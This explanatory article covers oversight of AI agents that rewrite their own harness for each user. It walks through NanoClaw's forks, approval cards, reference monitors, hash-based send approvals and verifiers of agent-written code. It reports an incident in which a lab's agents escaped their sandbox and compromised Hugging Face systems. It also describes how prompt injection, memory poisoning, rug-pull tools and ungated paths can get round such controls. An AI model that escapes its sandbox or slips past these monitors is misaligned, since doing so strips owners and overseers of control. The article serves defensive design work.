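# Oversight of AI agents that rewrite their own harness for each user

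## How each user's agent comes to run different code

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. In an agent that handles email, for example, the software fetches the mail, passes it to the model, checks whether the model's output contains an instruction to send a message, and either sends that message or holds it back. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold.

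Until recently, every user of a given agent ran much the same harness, so its developers could test and fix the code once and vouch for it to everybody. Language models now write code well enough that an owner can describe a change to the harness in a sentence and get working code back, and some agents change parts of their harness themselves. Two people who installed the same assistant on the same day can be running different programs a few months later, and nobody will have compared them. Oversight, meaning people's ability to know what an agent can do, to limit it and to correct it, has mostly relied on having one program to examine. That approach fails when there are thousands of different programs, and researchers and developers disagree about what should replace it.

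### The parts of a harness

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the layer of software between the model and the environment in which it acts. Their definition excludes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and whatever the agent works on, such as a mailbox. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, also distinguishes the harness from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel through which an agent reaches its users. For an email agent, the harness therefore includes the code that controls whether a draft is sent, but not the mailbox or the app store.

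Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they hypothesize that the scheme applies more widely. It fits a household assistant well enough. OpenClaw, an open-source program, is one such assistant. Imoh's *OpenClaw vs. Claude Code* describes it as a platform that runs around the clock across messaging channels, local files and outside services. Suppose such an assistant reads its owner's mail, keeps the calendar and answers over a chat app, and the owner wants it never to send mail without approval.

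| Component | What it governs | In the household assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a job, orders the steps and stops | It reads new mail, checks the calendar, drafts replies, and stops when the inbox is done |
| Context and memory | What the model sees at each step and what lasts between sessions | Today's messages, plus a note that the owner is away in August |
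| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how the model's text turns into one | Search mail, read the calendar, write a draft, send |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | "Keep replies short"; the steps for booking a dentist |
| Sandboxing | Technical walls around files, network and processes | One folder and the mail server, and nothing else on the computer |
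| Permission model | What happens automatically, what needs approval, what is off limits | Reading is automatic; sending waits for the owner's tap |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the agent's output, and records of what it did | A check that the recipient is in the address book; a log of every message |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, time limits, resuming after a crash | It retries a failed send and gives up after ten minutes |

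The first four components in the table determine what the agent is able to do, sandboxing and permissions determine what it is allowed to do, and the last two check its work and keep it going. Safety depends most on sandboxing, permissions and verification. Gertler and colleagues list sandboxing and permissions separately because each can fail while the other holds. If an assistant stays inside its sandbox but deletes every message in a mailbox it is entitled to open, permissions have failed. A process that has broken out of its sandbox is not subject to the approval rule. Verification may not prevent either accident, but people need the log to discover what happened.

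The other components also matter to safety. An owner who writes "always ask me before sending mail" into the standing instructions has added to operational knowledge, and the model will probably comply. But Gertler and colleagues point out that such guidance is only text the model sees, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. The same instruction would be enforced in a different component, and the owner may not notice the difference until the model fails to comply.

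People change harnesses because a better harness can help the same model complete more tasks. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) reports a comparison in which one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, with success rates from 68% to 88%. The harness can also change how safely a model behaves in tests, so an edit made for convenience may have unintended effects on safety.

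### Four depths of change

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a revision as a change to the harness only if it persists, so that a later run loads it. Learning a reusable procedure can count, but adding lines to a log or summarising an old conversation under fixed rules does not. The test is useful because agents now write a great deal of code while working. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the infrastructure that a system supplies from the tests, temporary tools and skills that an agent creates for itself. If the household assistant writes a script to sort one day's receipts, its harness changes only when it saves the script as a tool for next month.

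The shallowest lasting change is to memory and instructions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a file named CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions, and longer procedures go into skills, which are packages of instructions that often include code. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the body of a skill loads only when the agent uses it. A reviewer therefore has to read all the text that could reach the model, including text that is usually absent, and know what triggers each part. Liu lists memory poisoning and the slow drift of skill files among the risks specific to harnesses, and neither necessarily looks like an attack. For example, a stored note that "the owner doesn't mind about replies to the school" could be a faithful record, a misunderstanding, or something a stranger put into an email, so the reviewer also needs to know where it came from. Reading the note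 doesn't show how the model will act on it, so the reviewer has to run the agent and watch.

For tools and packages, the reviewer needs an inventory of which tools the agent can call, what code each one runs, which passwords and keys it holds, who publishes it, and its exact version. The version matters because of what security researchers call a rug-pull attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. A tool added with no bad intent can also cause harm. If the owner installs a better calendar tool that emails invitations to everyone at a meeting, the agent can now send email in a way that the approval rule for the send tool does not cover. A reviewer who examined only that rule would miss the problem because the rule has not changed.

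A change to the harness's own source code goes deeper because that code connects the other parts. Wei and colleagues distinguish such a change by its control over how components interact, not by how many files it touches. They observe that a change to shared context, scheduling or recovery can alter the conditions under which untouched components run. In the household assistant, someone might rewrite the retry routine so that it resends failed messages straight from a queue. If the approval check runs only before messages enter the queue, a message that the owner approved on Monday and then corrected could go out on Tuesday in its old form. To catch this, the reviewer has to look beyond the changed lines and follow every path in this fork's own code by which the model's text can become an outward action.

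Last, the owner can swap the model. This may be a one-word edit to a settings file, but it is the hardest of the four changes to review. Gertler and colleagues don't count the weights as part of the harness, but they still want any description of a harness to name the model and its version, partly because developers train models to work with particular harnesses. The reviewer has to find out which model fills each role, since helper agents may run on a different one, and whether the harness switches to another when the usual one is unavailable. Liu advises approving the model separately from the system it runs in. A reviewer can read instructions and code and compare them line by line, but, as Wei and colleagues note, tracing a difference in behaviour to a new model may take controlled experiments. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests after a model swap, however little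 of the code has changed.

### Where the changes come from

An agent's code most commonly changes because its owner asks a coding agent to edit the harness. NanoClaw, a small open-source assistant, makes this the normal way to add a feature. Large products have also moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* describes "mods", small functions in the programming language TypeScript that can rewrite prompts, block risky commands or replace built-in features. The user can write a mod or have Claude Code write it. This kind of change is in everyday use, though nobody knows how many people go as far as changing code. Zaninotto examined 246 open-source repositories (shared stores of code) that are harnesses for coding agents or contain one, and the most popular had between about 240,000 and 290,000 stars each on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is a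 bookmark, so the figures show great interest in customising agents but are little evidence of how far each installation has departed from the original.

The running agent can also change itself. Agents routinely update their own memory, and Claude Code, for example, can keep notes from one session to the next without anyone dictating them. Changes to code are harder to separate from the owner's edits, because a person who asks Claude Code for a mod is asking the program to change its own harness. For oversight, it matters whether a person wanted that particular change and had a chance to see it first. Agents that build and keep new tools on their own initiative during a job are still roughly at the developer-preview stage. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin that lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, do this. In a simulated office task with spreadsheets, the agent wrote itself tools for looking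 up and summarising data. The number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, although the first task took about 55% longer, and savings in time and computation appeared only from the second task on. The time and computation figures come from two reports that differ slightly, and nobody has repeated the runs under matched conditions, so they illustrate why an agent might make its own tools but are a weak measure of the benefit.

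The remaining origin is automatic search, but this is mainly research, and the forks that overseers deal with today come mostly from owners and their coding agents. In automatic search, a program proposes edits to a harness, scores each one against a set of tests, and keeps those that help. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that does this to its own harness, starting from records of its own failures. The search may fit its tests too closely. In *RRSI* (2026), the gains reached 14.1 points on the tasks used for the search but at most 4.7 on benchmarks outside them. A close fit to one household's tasks might not be a defect in a harness that serves only that household, but it would make forks differ more from one another. Researchers are still developing ways to measure whether models can do this work. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of whether models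 can create and develop their own harness. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. As late as December 2026, *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) reported that Claude Code and Codex run on rules of thumb chosen by their developers, such as a preset point at which to summarise a long session.

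### Forks, patches and what has to carry across

Programmers track changes to code with version control, software that stores every past state of a set of files and who made each change. The version of the household assistant that its developers maintain and publish is the *upstream*. An owner's copy that has changed from the upstream is a *fork*, and the accumulated difference between the two is the fork's *divergence*.

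Suppose the developers discover that the send tool accepts forged approvals. They correct the code and publish a *patch*, which is a list of exact edits. The patch applies mechanically to an unaltered copy, but someone has to *merge* it into a fork, which means combining upstream's edits with the fork's own. Version-control software does this automatically where the two sets of edits touch different lines. Where they touch the same lines, it stops and reports a conflict for a person or a coding agent to resolve. Even a merge without conflicts may not fix the flaw. If the owner's coding agent had earlier copied the sending code into a new file, the patch may merge cleanly into the old file, which the assistant no longer uses.

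A *version number*, such as 2.4.1, identifies one exact state of the upstream code. Developers use these numbers to announce fixes ("upgrade to 2.4.2"), and auditors use them to state what they examined. A fork that started from 2.4.1 may still display that number after a hundred changes. Those changes may have incidentally removed the flaw fixed in 2.4.2, fixed it another way, or introduced a worse one, and the owner cannot tell which from the number.

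Oversight of these diverging forks has to cover safety properties, fixes and audit results. A safety property is a condition that the agent's actions must always meet, such as never sending mail without approval. It has to hold in every fork, wherever the code that enforces it has ended up. A fix has to reach every fork that has the flaw and work there. An audit result is a conclusion about safety drawn from reading a harness's code or testing its behaviour. It has to stay true of the next fork, or there must be a way to tell that it no longer does. Achieving one of these does not ensure the others. For example, an owner can merge every patch on the day it appears and still have lost the approval rule because of that calendar tool.

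There are four main views of how to oversee these agents. Some would make each fork's owner responsible for it and keep the harness small enough that one person, helped by a coding agent, can understand it. Others would put the safeguards into a fixed core that neither the agent nor its extensions can change. Wang and Akella take this approach, with a verifier that checks each agent-written policy against set rules before it loads. A third group would let much more of the harness change, as long as every proposed change first passes tests or is approved by a reviewing model or a person. A fourth would manage all the forks together as a product family, as manufacturers do when they sell many variants of one program, with a formal list of the optional features and allowed combinations.

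## Oversight by the fork's owner

NanoClaw is a small assistant whose users add features by having a coding agent edit its code. It is a thorough attempt to make each owner responsible for their fork. Gavriel Cohen, a software developer, wrote it after trying OpenClaw as a sales manager for his marketing agency. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, he recalled that OpenClaw was soon doing an employee's work. Then, while searching its logs for a bug, he saw that it was saving every message from all his WhatsApp groups in plain text, although he had added it to only one group. He thinks people who run such an agent should check its code themselves rather than assume it is safe because it has a lot of stars.

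### A harness that one person can read

Few people could check OpenClaw that way. Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, says it has about 400,000 lines of code, which its developers wrote in weeks and nobody has reviewed. The browser engine Chromium is far larger, but people trust Google's review process. Most open-source projects have no such process and have to stay small enough for outsiders to read. Cohen says NanoClaw has about 3,000 lines and writes: "A competent developer can review the entire codebase in an afternoon." To keep it small, he adds a feature to the shared version only if he expects 80% to 90% of users to need it. Users who want other features add them to their own forks.

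Cohen also argues that unused features are dangerous. A harness that supports twenty messaging apps contains code for all twenty, even if its owner uses only two. An attacker may be able to reach the code for the other eighteen through prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. If the household assistant's owner uses only Signal, the fork has no WhatsApp code, so a flaw in that code can't affect it. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on the owner reading the code.

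Containers are meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A container is a sealed environment in which the operating system shows a program only the folders someone has shared with it. NanoClaw starts a fresh container each time an agent has work to do and destroys it afterwards. Each agent has its own, so the assistant in a family chat can't read the files of the one used for work. Passwords and keys stay outside the container. When the agent contacts a mail server, a small gateway adds the password to the request. The owner can set a rule in the gateway that lets the agent read mail without approval but not send it. If the household assistant's approval rule were set there, the model couldn't change it.

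Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, gave the idea much of its publicity. In a post reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026), he estimated the core at about 4,000 lines and liked that it "fits into both my head and that of AI agents", though he said he had only skimmed it quickly. He also described the general approach, in a passage Cohen proudly quotes, as writing "the most maximally forkable repo" and letting skills turn it into whatever configuration a user wants.

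The line counts make NanoClaw look somewhat easier to review than it is. It leaves much of the work, including session management, to Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around Claude Code. The 3,000 lines don't include the SDK, and the owner won't read it in an afternoon. Reading 3,000 lines in four hours also allows only about five seconds per line, which is enough to see what each file is for but hardly enough to trace every route by which the model's text becomes an action.

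NanoClaw's containers work well against a misbehaving agent, but less well against a mistake in NanoClaw's own code, which runs outside them on the owner's computer (the host). The operating system isolates the containers, but the host code chooses which folders to share with them and which agent receives which message. An error in that code can therefore share the wrong folder even when the container itself works correctly. Owners change the host code when they add a messaging app. To guard against accidental sharing, NanoClaw also keeps a list of permitted folders where the agent can't edit it.

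### How a skill changed the code in March 2026

In March 2026, a NanoClaw skill consisted of a text file of instructions and a set of code files with a working example of the feature (Cohen, *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)*, 2026). Suppose the household assistant already runs on WhatsApp, and its owner has changed how it formats messages and now wants to add Discord. The owner opens Claude Code in the folder that holds the fork and runs the Discord skill. Claude reads the instructions and merges the example code into the fork. The code merges cleanly into an unmodified copy, but in this fork it may alter the same lines as the owner's formatting changes. If so, Claude works out what each change was meant to do and writes lines that do both.

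At first a purpose-built program handled the merging. The project later replaced it with branches, which are parallel versions of the code in the version-control program Git. CodeDocs Vault's *Skills as Branches* describes the process. The Discord branch contained all the new files and edits to existing files that the feature required, along with an updated list of dependencies (the outside packages that the code relies on). Claude fetched the branch, merged it, resolved any conflicts, and then helped the owner create a Discord bot and enter its access token. Whenever the core changed, an automatic job merged the change into every skill branch and ran the tests. But those tests covered only the upstream version of each branch. Nobody upstream had tested Discord together with this owner's formatting, and the code Claude wrote to reconcile them existed only in this owner's fork.

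Cohen answers that the owner reviews exactly what a skill will add before installing it. Nick DiRienzo, in *What if NanoClaw skills didn't need to change the codebase?*, doubted that this would last. He ran NanoClaw at home and agreed with Cohen about containers, but noted that skills were instructions to modify the program's most critical code and its shared database. He argued that an owner who had added many skills and also had to keep up with upstream changes could no longer understand the resulting code in an afternoon. He also worried about patches, because a skill interwoven with the core has no version of its own, so the owner needs a trusted agent to watch for vulnerabilities and update the right places.

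DiRienzo built an alternative in which features plug into a core that they don't edit. In doing so, he removed about 7,800 lines of skill machinery and messaging code from the repository, more than twice the size of the 3,000-line core that Cohen advertised. No single owner would have installed all of it, but much of the code an owner might run was outside that core. His objection about patches was a little too strong once skills became Git branches. Git's history then recorded which branches a fork had merged, and a short script could list those with newer changes. The script couldn't determine whether the owner's reworked version of a skill still had the flaw that a newer change fixed.

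### From merged code to self-contained skills

In the interview Cohen conceded that owners had found updates frustrating once their forks diverged, and that the project hadn't explained well enough how to customise safely. He was drafting what he called a contract with fork owners, stating which parts of the code would stay stable and what owners had to do in return. His company, NanoCo, maintains customised forks for its customers, so it has its own reasons to make customised forks easier to update.

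The project then changed its contribution rules so that Claude installs a feature by copying files in, never by merging a branch as it had before. NanoClaw's *skills system*, a documentation page last modified in November 2026, describes the steps for Telegram. The coding agent fetches a branch that holds the code for all the messaging apps, copies out only the Telegram files and their tests, and adds one line to an existing file so that the program loads Telegram when it starts. It installs the one outside package Telegram needs, at an exact version. Then it builds the program and runs a test that fails if the added line or the package is missing. A separate file explains how to reverse each step.

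NanoClaw's guide to customising extends this to every change an owner makes. Each change should become a self-contained skill with its own tests, and a fork becomes a list of skills plus a "recipe" for how they fit together. Owners can still edit the code directly while they experiment, and a coding agent converts the result into a skill afterwards. Edits left in the core are not protected during an upgrade. For forks that have already diverged, NanoClaw offers a tool that records the owner's customisations in a migration guide and reapplies them to a clean copy of upstream. This avoids merge conflicts, but the reapplied code may differ somewhat from what the owner once read.

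This answers much of DiRienzo's objection. If owners follow the rules, a reviewer can start from a list of skills and check the line or two where each one touches the core, instead of searching the whole program. The program still grows with every feature, however, and the tests check less than an owner might assume. NanoClaw's *Writing skills* requires a test wherever a skill connects to existing code, and the usual test confirms that the program has registered the new feature. That test would pass even if the Telegram code acted on messages from strangers, or if a new mail skill sent messages by a route that the approval rule didn't cover. An owner who wants the approval rule to still hold after adding another skill has to write a test for the rule itself.

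The same page warns that skills are not sandboxed. The running assistant works inside a container, but a skill runs in the owner's Claude Code session on the host, with that session's permissions. A skill downloaded from a stranger is therefore one of the least contained parts of the system, and the only protection the page offers is advice to read the skill first.

### What the agent may change in itself

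NanoClaw's rules for changes that the running agent makes to itself are separate from those for changes the owner requests. NanoClaw's *Agent self-modification* lists these rules by type of change. An MCP server, in the third row, is a program that gives an agent extra tools through a common protocol.

| What the agent wants to change | Approval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory, standing instructions and working files | None | The edit takes effect at once and persists |
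| Software packages | An administrator taps Approve | NanoClaw rebuilds the agent's container with the package and restarts it |
| MCP servers | An administrator taps Approve | NanoClaw adds the tools and restarts the container |
| Its source code, its container settings file and the CLAUDE.md that NanoClaw assembles for it | Not possible | The agent can read these files but not write to them |

To add packages or tools, the agent submits a request, and an administrator, who in a household would be the owner, gets a card in a chat app. The card shows the package names or the command that starts the new server, along with the agent's stated reason. If NanoClaw can't find an administrator to send the card to, the request fails immediately. The developers require approval here because an agent would request more capability after a successful prompt injection. In that case the attacker also controls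 the stated reason, so the owner has to judge the package name or command without relying on that reason. A package request can't specify a version, so the owner's approval isn't tied to a particular release of the code.

When someone wants the agent's source code changed, the agent hands the work to a separate builder agent. According to NanoClaw's *Self Customize*, the agent does this so that the result stays small enough to review.

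Memory and standing instructions get much less oversight. The agent edits them directly, leaving no approval trail, and their folder isn't under version control, so an owner can see what changed last week only by comparing it with a backup. Many of these edits are harmless, and nobody wants to approve a note that they prefer short answers. But the misleading note about replies to the school would be saved the same way, and it would shape what the assistant drafts for months. With an approval rule at the gateway, each reply would still wait for the owner's approval, but how well this protected the owner would depend on how carefully they checked the reply that day.

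Some of an agent's lasting behaviour is set outside its code. Cohen once put an assistant in a WhatsApp group with his wife, who soon told him it would alert her when a certain pair of jeans went on sale. He suspected it was only claiming it would, so they asked it, and it described a job it had scheduled for nine every morning to check a list of shops. The job was a message the agent had arranged to receive, so reading all 3,000 lines of code wouldn't have revealed it.

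### Whether owners read their code

Nobody seems to have measured how many NanoClaw owners spend that afternoon. The nearest evidence is about developers who use coding agents, who are probably better at reading code than most people who want help with email.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 such developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people seldom understate their diligence, so 52% is more likely to be too high than too low. The survey also suggests that a fork may not stay small, since 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain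 over time.

Developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of past security incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets this way. That is mildly encouraging for Cohen's model, which gives owners a diff to look at whenever they install something.

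There is also experimental evidence on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figures may not apply to people protecting their own mailboxes, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the experiment, though. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode without them.

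User review can fail because of fatigue, but also because of the prompts themselves. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it permits whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports it traced of agents harming people's files, user review played a part in 105. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. Because all the reports involve harm, they can't show how often review works.

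An owner might instead write the rules in advance and be asked for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote policies beforehand. The written policies stopped less overreach than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded from this work that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

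NanoClaw's approvals may do better than this for new packages. Those requests should be rare, and people seem to pay more attention to rarer and larger questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. But a busy household might approve twenty outgoing emails a day, and by the second month the owner will probably be approving them with very little scrutiny.

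*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should review code, because human review increasingly becomes a formality under time pressure as agents write faster. That argument concerns companies with queues of changes, and an owner who adds one feature a month to a single assistant has no such queue. But an owner who can't read the code would still have to ask a coding agent whether the fork is safe. Karpathy counted on agents reading the code when he wrote that it fits into an agent's head as well as his own. Relying on an agent this way conflicts somewhat with Cohen's advice not to trust agents, although an agent that only reads the code can do less harm than one with access to the mail. A reviewing agent may also miss the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model. An owner who can program can at least check the reviewing agent's answer,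 since the code is 3,000 lines long.

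## A fixed core with variable extensions

An owner who can't read a fork's code might still trust it if one part of the code never varied. Supporters of a fixed core would let users and their agents change anything in the harness except a small component that every consequential action has to pass through. Auditors would examine that component closely but could mostly leave the extensions alone, because an extension could only request an action, which the core would then allow or block. In *Agent harness engineering*, Shaket (2026) similarly argues that capabilities are moving into the model, but the infrastructure around it has to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy.

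### The reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these requirements to agents. It also gives another reason not to rely on standing instructions for these checks: a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the emails and web pages it is meant to control, so a hostile email can override it.

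*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitor formally. Let *s* be the current state of whatever the policy depends on, such as the list of messages the owner has approved. When the agent proposes an action *t*, the monitor suspends the action and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). If the policy Π forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the action, keeps *s* and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise the action goes ahead and *s′* becomes the current state.

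The guarantee follows by induction. If the assistant starts in a permitted state, and the monitor allows an action only when the next state is also permitted, then the assistant is still in a permitted state after any number of actions. This reasoning does not depend on the extensions, so the property holds in every fork, including one whose mail tool hasn't been written yet, as long as the monitor checks every relevant action, nothing in the fork can alter the monitor, and the monitor is correct. The monitor is correct only if Δ predicts what each action really does and Π expresses the rule that people wanted.

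Testing can't give an assurance this general, because testers can only try forks that exist. But the argument depends heavily on its conditions. Even writing Π is hard. *Tether* (2026) warns that it is easy to make mistakes when writing realistic policies. It presents a 24-rule policy and uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify that the rules guarantee the intended properties over every possible sequence of actions.

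*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000), as summarised in *VIGIL* (2026), shows that a monitor that watches a run and halts it can enforce only safety properties. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a particular action, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Never send mail without approval" is a safety property. "Answer every invitation eventually" isn't, because at any given moment the assistant might still answer. "Reveal nothing about the owner's health" isn't one either, because checking it fully would require comparing the assistant's replies with those it would have written if the owner's health had been different, and the monitor sees only the run that happened.

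A monitor can do somewhat more if it can delay an action. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only release or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it, often without knowing enough. A monitor that can hold the action's effect and release it later can enforce strictly more properties. It must also tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the action had gone through.

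### "No message leaves without approval"

The household assistant's core could enforce this rule with hashes, short fingerprints computed from a message's exact text, attachments and recipients. When the owner approves a draft, the core stores its hash. When any part of the fork tries to send a message, the core computes that message's hash and checks it against the stored approvals. If it finds a match, it sends the message and deletes the approval so that it can't be reused. Otherwise, it holds the message and asks the owner. If the owner corrects a draft, the core cancels the old version's approval. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a harness from Amazon, uses hashes in the same way for build scripts. A person approves the exact bytes they read, and any later edit withdraws the approval.

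This core would catch Monday's uncorrected message when the faulty retry routine resends it, because the message must still pass through the core to go out and its approval no longer exists. The core would also hold invitations from the owner's new calendar tool if the tool sends them through the mail server.

The calendar tool might instead send a request to a calendar company's web service to create an event with six guests, and the company's servers would then email them. The core would treat this as an ordinary request to a permitted website, and the guests would receive an email that nobody approved. To prevent this, the core's designers would have to know that creating an event with guests sends email, and they would need similar knowledge of every other service an owner might add.

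Checks on tool calls miss actions that bypass the tools, such as a script that opens its own network connection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces policies in the operating system. This blocks more ways around the policies, but the operating system works with files, processes and connections and can't identify an invitation.

Designers can easily overestimate how many paths their checks cover, and an attacker needs only one open path. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' tools, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through its check. A later count on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the check. The paper withdrew the claim and disclosed six ungated paths among the system calls, the requests that programs make directly to the operating system. The check did cover all the tools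 themselves.

The core also has to resist tampering. NanoClaw makes its source read-only to the agent, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw locks the configuration too. According to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026), NemoClaw blocks all network traffic its rules don't allow and locks the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox. It keeps the agent's settings in a directory the agent can't change and verifies them by hash. NVIDIA says that even an agent under an attacker's control can't relax its own policy. This is the vendor's claim about its own product, and it depends on the agent being unable to escape the sandbox. Shaket's article opens with an incident in July 2026 in which a frontier lab's agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation, reached the internet and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI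 models.

Even a perfect core would let through a harmful message that the owner approved, because the theorem covers only approval. Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to draft a reply giving away the family's holiday dates, and the owner taps Approve without reading it closely. The property still holds, even though a burglar could now learn when the house will be empty. Given how few people refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the rule probably often fails to protect owners from harm in this way.

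### NonnaClaw: extensions as configuration

DiRienzo's NonnaClaw applies the idea to a household assistant. It is an alternative to NanoClaw's skills, which change its code, and gets its features from MCP servers, the programs that give agents extra tools. *What if NanoClaw skills didn't need to change the codebase?* explains that an MCP server offers all its tools to any program that connects. An agent connected directly to a WhatsApp server could therefore message anyone, including people outside the chat it was meant to serve.

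NonnaClaw puts two small programs between the agent and the servers. A bridge starts each server, polls it for incoming messages and passes outgoing requests to it. A scoping proxy sits between the agent and the bridge. For each chat group, it has a list of permitted tools and fixed values for some of their parameters. For example, the assistant in the family chat can send messages only to that chat, and it can't see tools that aren't on its list. Both programs run on the host, because a compromised agent could get around them if they shared its container.

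A skill then needs only a configuration file and a page of instructions. DiRienzo built one for WhatsApp and one for GitHub, and tested them by asking the assistant over WhatsApp what his last code change had been. The core's size changed by only about 170 lines. This design would make an overseer's job much easier, because two owners' forks could differ only in which servers they list and what they permit, and a reviewer could compare those lists in minutes.

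However, the trusted part also includes the MCP servers, which run on the host alongside the proxy. The proxy checks what the agent asks a server to do, not what the server does afterwards, so a WhatsApp server with a malicious update could message anyone. DiRienzo wanted to put the servers in containers too, but found that many aren't packaged for it. For now, an owner who installs a new server is adding a stranger's code to the part of the system that is supposed to stay fixed. NonnaClaw, as DiRienzo describes it, also restricts recipients but doesn't ask for approval, so the proxy would need an addition to enforce the household's rule.

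### Checking an agent's code before it loads

Configuration can't express everything an owner might want. A more ambitious core would accept new code from the agent, but only after proving that it has certain properties. Linux has done this for years with eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. A fault there can crash the whole system, but Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) explains that the risk is tolerable because the programs use a specialised bytecode that doesn't run the way normal code does, and because an algorithm verifies each one first.

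*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes how eBPF programs run in the Linux kernel. Someone attaches a program to a kernel event, such as the opening of a file, and the program runs whenever that event occurs. Before the kernel loads the program, a verifier analyses the code and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded, that it touches only memory it is allowed to access, and that it calls the kernel's functions with the right types of data. This means it also rejects some harmless code that it can't analyse. The verifier doesn't check a program's purpose. Attackers have used eBPF programs to break out of containers, which is one reason Linux generally lets only privileged users load them.

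Wang and Akella, at the University of Texas at Austin, apply this design to agents in a harness called ext. Its verifier must prove that each policy an agent writes satisfies the rules. A policy might decide when to summarise a long session, what the summary should keep or how much reasoning effort the model should use. For the household assistant, a rule could require every summary to preserve the owner's standing instructions. The agent could then rewrite its summarising policy every week, and nobody would have to read the new versions to know that the summaries still included those instructions.

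In the demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 built a server like that of the social network Mastodon while limited to seeing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. The demonstration compared ext with ordinary Claude Code, which ends a session if the context fills up again right after a summary three times in a row. The timing of the summaries decided whether the build finished. Each setup ran only once, so the result illustrates why control over its harness might be useful to an agent but is weak evidence of how much the agent gains. The demonstration also didn't test whether the verifier stops harmful policies.

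L3M gives a fuller picture of what such a verifier can check. Its developers wrote it in Lean, and its agents extend it in Lean. Permissions take the form of *capability tokens*, values that only the harness can create. A network token, for example, names the hosts that its holder may contact. An agent that keeps repeating some chore can write a program to do it, and L3M offers the program as a new tool the next time the agent starts, if it passes these checks:

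- The code contains only approved constructs, with no unsafe operations and no way to make its own tokens.
- The program declares which kinds of effect it needs, such as reading files or using the network. If it uses one that it hasn't declared, it won't compile.
- The agent already holds tokens that cover those effects.

The assistant could therefore write itself a better tool for sorting mail, but not one that contacts a host the owner never named. A reviewer could tell from the tool's declaration what kinds of effect it can have, without reading the rest of the tool.

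Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved properties of the individual checks but only argue, without a proof, that the checks together ensure confinement. They trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs, and they have not proved that malicious code can't affect the host while L3M is loading it. They also assume that an attacker may take over the model completely, in which case the tokens limit the damage to what the agent was already allowed to do.

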